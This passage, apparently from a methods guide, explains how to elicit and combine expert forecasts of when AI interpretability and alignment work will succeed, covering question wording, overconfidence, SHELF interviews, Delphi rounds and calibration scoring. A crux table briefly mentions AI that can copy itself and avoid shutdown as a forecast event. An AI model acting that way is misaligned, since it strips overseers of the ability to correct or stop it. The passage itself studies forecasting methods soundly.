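**Splitting the event.** Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people expected a task to take longer if they first listed its parts. Listing alternative ways an event could happen tends to have the opposite effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people give a higher total probability to a list of specific causes than to the general category that contains them. An interpretability question that first lists every remaining obstacle will therefore probably get later dates than one that first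 lists every promising method.

### One interpretability question in four versions

An alignment study can measure some of these effects on its own panel. The question's format and the warm-up questions are the obvious things to vary, since they may have changed the AI forecasts most. The versions below use the hidden-aims test described earlier, which a team passes by identifying at least 18 of 20 planted aims.

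- **A (fixed years, direct):** "How likely is it that a team will have passed the test by the end of 2028? By the end of 2031? 2036? 2046?"
- **B (fixed probabilities, direct):** "By the end of which year will there be a 10% chance that a team has passed the test? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? Write 'never' for any probability you think it will not reach."
- **C (fixed years, steps first):** "How likely is it that a team will have identified at least 10 of the 20 aims by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046? At least 15?" Then version A.
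- **D (fixed probabilities, steps first):** "By the end of which year will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a team has identified at least 10 of the 20 aims? At least 15? Write 'never' where it applies." Then version B.

Every version ends by asking how likely it is that any team will *ever* pass. Versions A and C should also explain that each probability includes all earlier years, so the probabilities can't fall from one year to the next. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers ask test respondents to explain aloud how they interpret and answer the questions. This would also catch experts who treat the years as separate periods.

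The organisers could sort a panel of forty experts into ten groups of four people with similar employers and views of interpretability, then give each member of a group a different version at random. Each version would get ten experts, and the proponents couldn't all end up with version B by chance. Each expert should stay with one format, as AI Impacts' respondents do, to avoid confusion.

Forty experts would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in 2023. Suppose about two thirds of the experts' median times lie within a factor of 2.2 of the typical answer. If twenty experts saw fixed years and twenty saw fixed probabilities, a twofold difference between the groups would be about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With only twelve experts in total, it would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

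A small panel can instead answer both formats, with the order chosen at random for each expert. If an expert's two curves contradict each other, the organisers would then point this out and ask which curve the expert stands by. They should keep the original answers, because only the answers to the first format are unaffected by seeing the other.

### Reporting the spread

Suppose the organisers draw a curve through each expert's points and average the probabilities that a team will have passed by the end of 2036. They might get these hypothetical results:

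| | Direct | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 52% | 42% |
| Fixed years | 40% | 26% |

The average over the four versions is 40%. Switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years lowers the forecast by 14 points on average, and asking about the steps first lowers it by 12. The organisers should publish something like "40%, with averages from 26% to 52% depending on the wording", along with the four curves, the number of experts behind each, and the sampling error, since part of the range will be due to chance, especially with ten experts per version.

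A funder can then see whether the wording affects the decision. If the agenda is worth supporting at anything above 20%, all four versions lead to the same choice. If the threshold is 45%, only version B justifies the grant, and the funder needs better evidence than this panel can provide.

Inviting more experts doesn't remove this uncertainty. The 2023 survey had about 1,700 usable answers on human-level AI, so Grace and colleagues could estimate the average respondent's view quite precisely for the wordings they used, but the estimates from the two formats still differed by 17 years. A study that uses a single wording has the same uncertainty, but its results don't show it.

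### Nobody knows which format is more accurate

In 2017 Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" on which format gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two. Five years later Zhang and colleagues were still calling for research on the question. Averaging is a sensible hedge, but if one format is accurate and the other is badly biased, the average is worse than the accurate format alone.

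To find out which question format produces more accurate forecasts, researchers would need to assign the formats at random, wait for the outcomes and score each group separately. Respondents' forecasts in the 2016 survey implied that about four of the specific achievements it asked about would happen by January 2022, but only two had. Researchers could now try again with more recent outcomes, because AI Impacts has published its anonymised 2023 data.

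Even if one format proved clearly more accurate, it might not be the better one for questions about alignment. Fixed probabilities tend to produce earlier dates than fixed years, so they will score better when progress is faster than respondents expected and worse when it is slower. If AI abilities arrive early and interpretability arrives late, the format that did best at predicting AI abilities could do worst at predicting interpretability.

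## Getting a usable range of dates from each expert

Whichever format the organisers choose, most experts will probably give a range of dates that is too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision. They measure it by asking people for ranges on questions with known answers and counting how often the ranges contain the right answer. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people's 90% confidence ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

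Experts' predictions are more accurate than novices', but *Overconfidence over the Lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) notes that experts also give narrower ranges, so the two groups are often about equally overprecise.

Soll and Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a team will first pass the hidden-aims test for interpretability between 2030 and 2040. If the 40% figure applied, that ten-year range would need to be 25 years long.

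The size of the error varies a lot between tasks, so stretching everyone's range by the same factor may not correct it. The psychologist Jon Baron argues in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) that no mathematical fix will work consistently, but he thinks some psychological ones might help a lot.

People don't distinguish well between levels of confidence. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on his training courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure they would not exceed, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" they would not exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that "95%" meant little more to them than "very likely". Similarly, David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90%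 ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

People may also give narrow ranges because they are more useful in conversation. If a colleague asks when debate will work, "between 2027 and 2090" is safe but unhelpful. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, argues that people carry this habit of trading accuracy for informativeness into experiments. It also notes that people who rate their confidence in answers they have already given are sometimes underconfident, at least on easy questions, whereas people who produce ranges almost never are. If the essay is right, organisers should tell experts that a wide range is acceptable and ask them to judge ranges as well as produce them.

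### Separate limits and a confidence rating

The simplest change is to ask for the two ends of the range separately. For an 80% range of dates, the organisers would ask:

1. Which year is so early that there is a 90% chance that success comes later?
2. Which year is so late that there is a 90% chance that success comes earlier?
3. Which year is your best estimate?

Soll and Klayman think this helps because people search their memory once for each limit and so find more varied evidence. According to the essay on overconfidence, 80% ranges contained the correct answer 39% of the time when people stated a single range and 57% of the time when they gave the two limits separately. That is a large improvement, but more than two in five answers still fell outside the range.

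Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts choose their own level of confidence. According to *How To Survey Confidence*, experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. A comparison group used a three-point version, in which the organisers set the confidence level in advance.

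This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants were specialists answering questions in their own fields. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' three studies, of 21, 24 and 34 people, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In the second and third studies, the four-step version did better than the three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the improvement may be large or almost zero. In *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues (2018) recommend the protocol, which includes the four-step question, to conservation researchers.

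When experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose one expert gives a best guess of 2034 and a range from 2030 to 2042 with 60% confidence. A simple way to get an 80% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives roughly 2029 to 2045. This is probably too narrow, because the outer parts of a range usually hold less probability per year than the middle. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the range would have to widen by about half rather than a third.

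### Spreading probability over bins

A third approach makes experts consider every possible date. The organisers divide the whole span into bins, such as "2027–2030" and "2031–2035", and the expert gives each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. The organisers then work out a 90% range from the bins.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, compared bins with directly stated 90% ranges in three experiments:

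| What people estimated | People | Stated ranges containing the truth | Ranges from bins containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| When US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The bins did better each time, mainly because they gave wider ranges. In the experiment on presidents, the ranges averaged 36 years with bins and 18 years when people stated them directly. The midpoints of the bin ranges were no closer to the truth. The Pittsburgh experiment also tested asking for the two limits separately, and this did no better than asking for a single range. That result is a reason to be cautious about Soll and Klayman's remedy.

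Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that filling in bins makes people less confident. They suspected that people put some probability in nearly every bin because they think they are supposed to, even when they consider an outcome impossible. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some also filled in bins, and then everyone rated their confidence in their prediction. Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In two of the studies, it raised their estimated chance of being within five points of the right score by about five percentage points. Most people had put the bulk of their probability close to their own prediction, and seeing this apparently reassured them.

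In the same two studies, Hu and Simmons had some people mark which outcomes were possible before filling in the bins. More than 60% of them assigned probability to an outcome they had not marked as possible.

Whether the bins changed anyone's mind may not matter much to an organiser who only wants ranges that contain the truth more often. The bigger worry is that the result depends on how the organiser divides the bins. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave narrower ranges than people who saw ten. When O'Hagan asked people how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, they gave an average probability of 7.7% to a single bin for fewer than 60 medals, but 10.4% in total when he split that bin in two. This sample was also small, but people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. A form that lists 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately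 but groups the 2040s together will therefore probably make early success look more likely.

None of the participants in the bin experiments were experts answering questions about their own field, but Hu and Simmons's results suggest that showing late dates to an expert who considers them implausible isn't enough. The expert probably needs a reason to take those dates seriously, such as an account of how the agenda could stall for twenty years.

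### The SHELF interview

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, builds such challenges into an interview. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield for groups of experts, but SHELF's home page says that it needs only trivial changes for a single one. A trained interviewer, called a facilitator, takes each expert through the same steps. For dates, supposing that the agenda succeeds, they would go roughly like this:

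1. **Plausible range.** The expert names an earliest and a latest date outside which success would be very surprising. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine hearing that a team had succeeded just after the latest date. If the expert's first thought isn't that the report must be wrong, the range is too narrow.
2. **Median.** The expert picks a date that success is equally likely to come before or after.
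3. **Quartiles.** The expert splits each half into two equally likely parts. With a median of 2034, an expert might choose 2030 and 2040.
4. **Challenge.** The facilitator checks whether the expert really considers the four periods equally likely. Would the expert be equally happy to bet on success by 2030 and on success after 2040?
5. **Feedback.** The facilitator fits a curve and reads back some of its consequences, and the expert revises any answer that looks wrong.

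Asking first for the earliest and latest plausible dates makes the expert think about extremes before settling on a central date. The expert also supplies all the numbers, so the facilitator doesn't introduce an anchor. O'Hagan expects the two limits to pull the expert's median in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. That may be optimistic for dates, because a plausible range of 2027 to 2070 is centred on 2048 and might shift a median of 2034 to a later year.

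SHELF's developers prefer quartiles to 90% or 95% ranges because people judge small probabilities badly. Budescu and Du's results support this preference, though people whose 50% ranges are too wide would also give quartiles that are too far apart. But quartiles give little information about the extremes. An expert whose lower quartile is 2030 might give success by 2028 a 2% chance or a 15% chance, and that difference may matter a great deal to a funder. Organisers can ask for the 2028 probability separately.

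There is no direct evidence that the full interview gives better ranges than the alternatives. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which leading procedure is most accurate, because a proper test would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, to answer questions whose answers later became known. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compared five procedures for healthcare decisions and did not recommend any particular one. An organiser with little time could reasonably use SHELF's plausible range and imagined report, and add the four-step method's confidence rating.

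### From three dates to a curve

The organisers fit a smooth curve through the three dates because a funder may ask something that the dates alone don't cover. As before, the organisers first ask whether the agenda will ever succeed, and the experts give their dates assuming that it will.

In December 2026, a hypothetical researcher considers when a team will pass the hidden-aims test. She thinks there is a 30% chance that no team ever will. Assuming one does, she puts the chance that it happens by the end of 2028 at 10%, by the end of 2034 at 50% and by the end of 2047 at 90%. Those dates are 2, 8 and 21 years away.

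Her answers are lopsided. The median is 6 years after the first date, but the last date is 13 years after the median. This is common for dates, because success can't come before now but it can take a very long time. The curve should therefore start at zero and have a long tail to the right. The gamma curve does this, and its height at time *t* is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* controls the shape and *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis. Software tries different values of *k* and *θ* until the fitted probabilities are as close as possible to the expert's, usually by minimising the total squared difference. For this researcher, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 6.76 years fit almost perfectly. Multiplying the fitted probabilities by her 70% chance of eventual success gives the overall ones:

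| By the end of | Her answer, given success | Fitted curve, given success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 2030 | | 24% | 17% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 75% | 53% |
| 2047 | 90% | 90% | 63% |

The organisers now read the result back to her: "Your answers imply a 17% chance that a team passes by the end of 2030 and a 53% chance by the end of 2040. That leaves 17% for later dates and 30% for never. Is that what you think?"

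Suppose she replies that 17% by 2030 is much too high and that 10% would be about right. She can get there by changing either her dates or her probability of never. If she keeps her dates, she would have to raise the probability of never from 30% to about 59%. She will probably find that absurd and make her early dates later instead. The organisers should let her choose, then fit the curve again and read the new numbers back to her.

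The choice between sensible curves matters little in the middle of the range but much more at the extremes. A lognormal curve, which also starts at zero and has a long right tail, fits her three answers slightly less well than the gamma curve but gives the same 17% and 53% after rounding. Assuming success, the gamma curve gives a 4% chance that it comes in the first year and a 0.2% chance that it comes after 2076, whereas the lognormal gives 1% and 1.8%. Her three answers aren't enough to show which curve is better, so an organiser who needs those figures should ask for them directly.

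Grace and colleagues also fitted a gamma curve to each AI researcher's three survey answers. But a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't include a chance that the event never happens. If the organisers had fitted one directly to the expert's overall probabilities of 7%, 35% and 63%, it would have reached roughly 90% by 2076, even though she put the chance of success at no more than 70%.

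One smooth curve can also hide a split in what an expert believes. An expert may expect AI assistants to solve alignment within three years if they can solve it at all, and expect people to need three decades otherwise. With one of SHELF's online tools, the expert first estimates how likely each case is and then gives a separate set of dates for each, so the combined curve can have two peaks.

### How a bell curve puts success in the past

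The normal distribution (the bell curve) is a poor choice for dates because it is symmetrical and extends forever in both directions. To match the researcher's median of 8 years and her 90% date of 21 years, the curve needs a standard deviation of about 10 years. Assuming success, it then gives a 21% chance that a team passed the test before the end of 2026, which she knows did not happen.

Matching her 10% date instead reduces the probability on impossible dates, those before 2026, to about 4%. But the curve then reaches 90% in 2040, seven years before her own 90% date. Cutting off the part before 2026 and rescaling the rest doesn't help either, because it changes all the dates she gave.

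Organisers can make this mistake by accident. According to *Getting Started with SHELF*, the software fits only the normal curve and a similar symmetrical one unless the user enters a limit. Entering a lower limit of zero adds the gamma and the lognormal. The expert also has to see the fitted curve, because only the expert can say whether its differences from their answers matter. In the guide's example, an expert gives a 25% chance that a candidate wins at most a quarter of the votes, and the fitted curve gives 28.3%.

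In a 2014 workshop that O'Hagan ran for the UK health department, five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical. O'Hagan pointed out that the lognormal curve that replaced it ruled out any fall of more than 2%. They agreed this was not strictly realistic but decided they could ignore such a large fall.

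### Training the experts

The European Food Safety Authority learned how much training matters when it first tried to collect probabilities by email. It sent the experts detailed written instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them. That failure prompted O'Hagan's online course on making these judgments. At the 2014 workshop, where the experts met in person, they spent the whole morning on training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence.

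For an alignment panel, the practice exercise should include a question about an event that has a real chance of never happening, because "supposing it succeeds" is probably the hardest instruction to follow. The facilitator can also ask for an overall 50% date, which takes the chance of never into account. In the example above, that date falls in late 2039, five years after the researcher's median given success. An expert who gives a 30% chance of never but the same year for both dates has probably misunderstood one of the questions.

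Teaching people to understand the questions is easier than teaching them to give wider ranges. Prims and Moore report that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but that such feedback is rare in ordinary life. Alignment researchers don't get it on forecasts for 2040. They could practise on AI questions that resolve within weeks, though nobody has shown that the skill carries over to dates decades away. Evidence is also mixed on whether practice with one question format can train people for another. Haran and colleagues found that people who had used bins later gave wider direct ranges, about 21 years compared with 16, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce the effect.

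### Experts who refuse to give numbers

Some experts will say that any number they gave would be made up. They may well be right, and the organisers should ask why they think so before pressing them for a number. If an expert thinks the criterion is meaningless, the question may be faulty, and the organisers should record the objection and perhaps rewrite the criterion.

If the expert is merely uncomfortable with percentages, the SHELF questions about medians and quartiles are useful because the expert only has to judge which periods are equally likely. The organisers can also offer a choice between two imaginary prizes, both payable at the end of 2035. The expert wins the first if a team has passed the test by then, and the second by drawing a red ball from a bag of ten balls. If the expert prefers the bag when it holds three red balls but prefers the test when it holds one, their probability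 is between 10% and 30%. The organisers should keep that range and not replace it with 20%.

Words such as "unlikely" are a last resort, because people use them for very different probabilities. If an expert will only answer in words, the organisers can at least assign each word a probability range, as Grace and colleagues did when they defined "unlikely" as 10–40%.

Organisers should not record an expert who still declines as "never" or as 50%. Suppose five of twenty panellists refuse, and four of the five are sceptics who think the agenda is too confused to forecast. A curve based on the other fifteen would make the panel look more hopeful than it is, so the organisers should publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them beside the curve.

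## Running Delphi rounds and structured discussion

Once each expert has given a range of dates, the organisers can combine the answers straight away or first let the experts learn from one another. Sharing can spread useful information, since one expert may know of a failed experiment that nobody else has heard about. But experts also learn which answers would make them look foolish, and may move away from those for that reason alone. Delphi and the IDEA protocol both try to spread the information while limiting the social pressure.

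A Delphi usually goes like this:

1. Each expert answers privately and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, including those behind the most extreme answers.
3. Each expert answers again, privately, and is free to keep the first answer.
4. The organisers repeat the feedback and revision until they reach a stopping point that they chose in advance.

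Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, or when answers stop changing much, for example when the median and quartiles all shift by less than a year between rounds. Agreement is a poor stopping rule, because organisers who continue until the panel agrees will probably get agreement whether or not anyone has learned anything.

Suppose a panel's median date for a team passing the hidden-aims test is 2034. One expert says 2028 because she assumed the team could look at the training data, which the criterion forbids. Another says 2055 because he took part in an unpublished attempt that failed badly. After the panel reads both explanations, the first expert corrects her date and several colleagues move theirs later. The panel now agrees more because its members have corrected a mistake and learned about the failed attempt.

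### Adding a conversation: the IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As Hemming and colleagues describe it, experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate. They may consult anyone except their fellow panellists. The organisers hold back background material until the discussion to avoid anchoring the first estimates. For a quantity, experts answer the four-step question described earlier. For the probability of a single event, such as a pass by 2030, they give a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best guess.

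The organisers then plot everyone's ranges on one graph under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion by email, by phone or in a workshop. The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value that high or that low. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, since groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12, and allow two to six weeks from the first question to the last answer.

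In their worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first estimates were 0.5 or lower, but the other was so high that the mean was 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of discussion, because the median of the first answers was already no higher than 0.5. Unlike a median, though, discussion can show whether the person with the strange answer has misread the units or knows something important.

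### Comparisons with averages and meetings

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group methods.

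In a later experiment, published in 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions by Delphi, in ordinary meetings or by one of two other methods. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the methods, though Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of people's own earlier estimates. In support of IDEA's extra step, Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that a single discussion stage made a standard Delphi more accurate, but several of them helped develop the IDEA protocol.

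Delphi probably beats averaging the panellists' first answers, but by an uncertain margin. Many of the experiments used students and questions with answers that somebody could look up. A panellist who is wrong about the length of a river may well learn it from another who knows, but nobody on an alignment panel knows when interpretability will succeed.

### How a panel can agree and get worse

Averages work well when people's errors differ and partly cancel out, but feedback can make the errors more alike. For example, five experts might predict success in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2048, when it actually comes in 2044. Their mean is 2036. If the organisers report the median, 2034, and everyone moves halfway towards it, the dates become 2032, 2033, 2034, 2035 and 2041, with a mean of 2035. The range shrinks from eighteen years to nine and no longer includes the right answer, and the mean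 is a year further off.

If the expert who said 2048 had instead explained the obstacle she had in mind and persuaded the other four to add four years to their estimates, the mean would have risen to about 2039. The spread would have narrowed in this case too, so a funder can't tell from it which of these happened.

In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students the same factual questions five times and let some of them see other people's estimates between rounds. Those students gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve. In a 2017 experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues, each person saw the answers of only a few others and nobody was especially influential. This time the group mean became more accurate, because people who started close to the truth moved less than people who started far from it.

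In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that forecasters who received one another's reasons changed their answers less often than those who received only numbers or no feedback, but their changes tended to be improvements. An organiser who circulates only a median and a histogram therefore leaves out the reasons, which are the more useful part of the feedback.

### Delphi studies about AI

A Delphi can collect questions as well as forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used one to choose research priorities for AI forecasting. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions. The organisers merged the answers into a list and sent it back for comments, and 12 of the 15 then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They gave the highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how to validate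 forecasts of AI progress. They rated the question of how effective long-term AI forecasts can be at 4.1 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest of any question. An alignment study could use a similar first round to collect the obstacles facing an agenda before asking experts when it will succeed.

The largest Delphi on AI risk is much closer to a standard one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments and a summary of those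 comments. The form already showed their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

On average, experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continued, and 9% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The organisers didn't define those efforts because they worried that specific figures would anchor people, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

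Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment. The study had a consensus rule for the ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, but not for these probabilities. The rule required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

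By this rule, experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Some of the difference comes from the rule itself. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the answers must be 5s, so the 60% requirement is nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the answers are 3s. Organisers who plan to announce a consensus should check how often random answers would satisfy their rule.

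SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has used expert judgments as inputs to larger risk models. In a 2025 pilot, its researchers asked experts to use scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. In a second project that year, they broke nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. Human experts in a Delphi, and language models simulating experts, estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they caused. The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation.

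Breaking a forecast into steps lets specialists answer only the questions they know about, and readers can see which step matters most. But a Delphi won't correct an error that the whole panel makes, and such errors compound when the steps are multiplied together. If a model multiplies five numbers and each is 20% too high, the result is about two and a half times too high.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

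Panellists in an ordinary Delphi can read an opposing argument and ignore it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with eleven participants who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

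The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The organisers turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions, which participants were supposed to answer in about ten minutes, and four questions got closer to an hour.

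After the discussion, the sceptics' median had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the public and political reaction to GPT-4. One had moved some probability from extinction or collapse to an AI takeover that people survive, which the question didn't count. (Greenblatt raised a related objection to the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. He considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, so he thought the focus on extinction might be misleading.) The project had no comparison group that answered again after two months without the discussion, so it couldn't measure how much the discussion changed the forecasts.

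Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each camp could describe the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. The cruxes give a better idea of what divided them:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Sceptics' risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
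| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| An "alignment solution" | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The first question was one of the best for bringing the camps together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. It mattered to the sceptics because they distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. Of the events due by 2030, each camp would learn most from whether people on its own side changed their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics.

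The last row is the most relevant to a study of alignment. Both camps gave a 5% chance of a solution by 2030, but one thought a solution would remove most of the danger and the other thought it would make no difference. Forecasters can therefore agree on a date while disagreeing completely about whether the work matters. The 5% is only one point on the curve, and it came from one of the ten-minute questions.

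The camps disagreed less about the long run than about this century, so much of their apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

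Small changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described some shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory had become more precise. An organiser who promises a funder that discussion will produce a single agreed date is likely to disappoint them. A more realistic goal is a list of the evidence each side would need to see to change its mind.

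### A schedule for one interpretability agenda

A panel of ten proponents and ten sceptics could forecast the hidden-aims test in three rounds over about eight weeks. Unlike in a standard Delphi, the organisers would show the panel the reasons before the numbers, so that they can separate the effects of the two.

| Round | What panellists have seen | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weeks 1–3) | The criterion, the assumptions about funding and a practice exercise | A probability of never, a range of dates, reasons and the main obstacles |
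| 2 (weeks 4–6) | Everyone's reasons without names, a briefing from each side and a call with an opponent, but no forecasts | Revised answers and what changed their minds |
| 3 (weeks 7–8) | Everyone's second-round forecasts under code names, with the median and spread | Final answers |

During the calls, each proponent and sceptic would look for an event in the next year or so that would bring them closer. Suppose the proponent gives a 60% chance of a pass by 2036 and the sceptic 20%. They consider whether a team will identify 10 of the 20 aims by the end of 2027. The proponent thinks this is 60% likely, and would raise their forecast of a pass to 70% if it happened and lower it to 45% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, and would go up to 60% or down to 10%. The gap between their forecasts would shrink from 40 points to 10 if the team succeeded and to 35 if it failed, so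 a funder has a good reason to pay for that experiment early.

Herding would show up mainly in the third round. If the spread hardly changes after three weeks of argument but halves once panellists see the group's numbers, they are probably following one another. Other warning signs are panellists who move towards the median but can't say why, and ranges that narrow although nobody has presented new evidence. None of these signs proves herding, because learning that fifteen well-informed colleagues disagree with you is itself evidence, particularly if you know little about the obstacle that worries them. The organisers should therefore publish the second-round forecasts beside the final ones.

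Dropouts can also change a panel's average, which can be mistaken for people changing their minds. Suppose ten proponents give an average chance of 60% by 2036 and ten sceptics give 20%, for a panel average of 40%. If five sceptics and one proponent then drop out, and their answers matched their group's average, the average of the remaining fourteen is 46%, though nobody has become more optimistic. Hemming and colleagues exclude people who dropped out after the first round from the final result, which is reasonable only if the dropouts resemble those who stayed.

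In the MIT study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, so some dropout is likely even in a well-run Delphi. The organisers of an alignment panel can compare the first-round answers of experts who left with those of experts who stayed, separately for each camp. They can also ask everyone who leaves for a final forecast and a reason, because sceptics who were too busy should be counted separately from sceptics who decided the exercise was pointless.

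## Testing experts on questions with known answers

After the last round, the organisers have final forecasts but don't know which experts to trust. Since they can't wait until 2040 to find out, they can ask the same experts seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. Roger Cooke's method, called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions.

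Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the usual format. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should land in the lowest bin for 5% of questions, in each middle bin for 45% and in the highest bin for 5%.

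### The calibration score

Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of seeds that actually landed in each bin, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares. The relative information measures how far apart they are:

*I(s, p)* = Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*)

*I(s, p)* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The test statistic is 2*N* · *I(s, p)*, where *N* is the number of seeds. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least that large by chance. Organisers read this probability off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

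Suppose an expert answers ten seeds and the true values fall 3, 3, 2 and 2 across the bins:

| Where the truth fell | Expected share | Actual share | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
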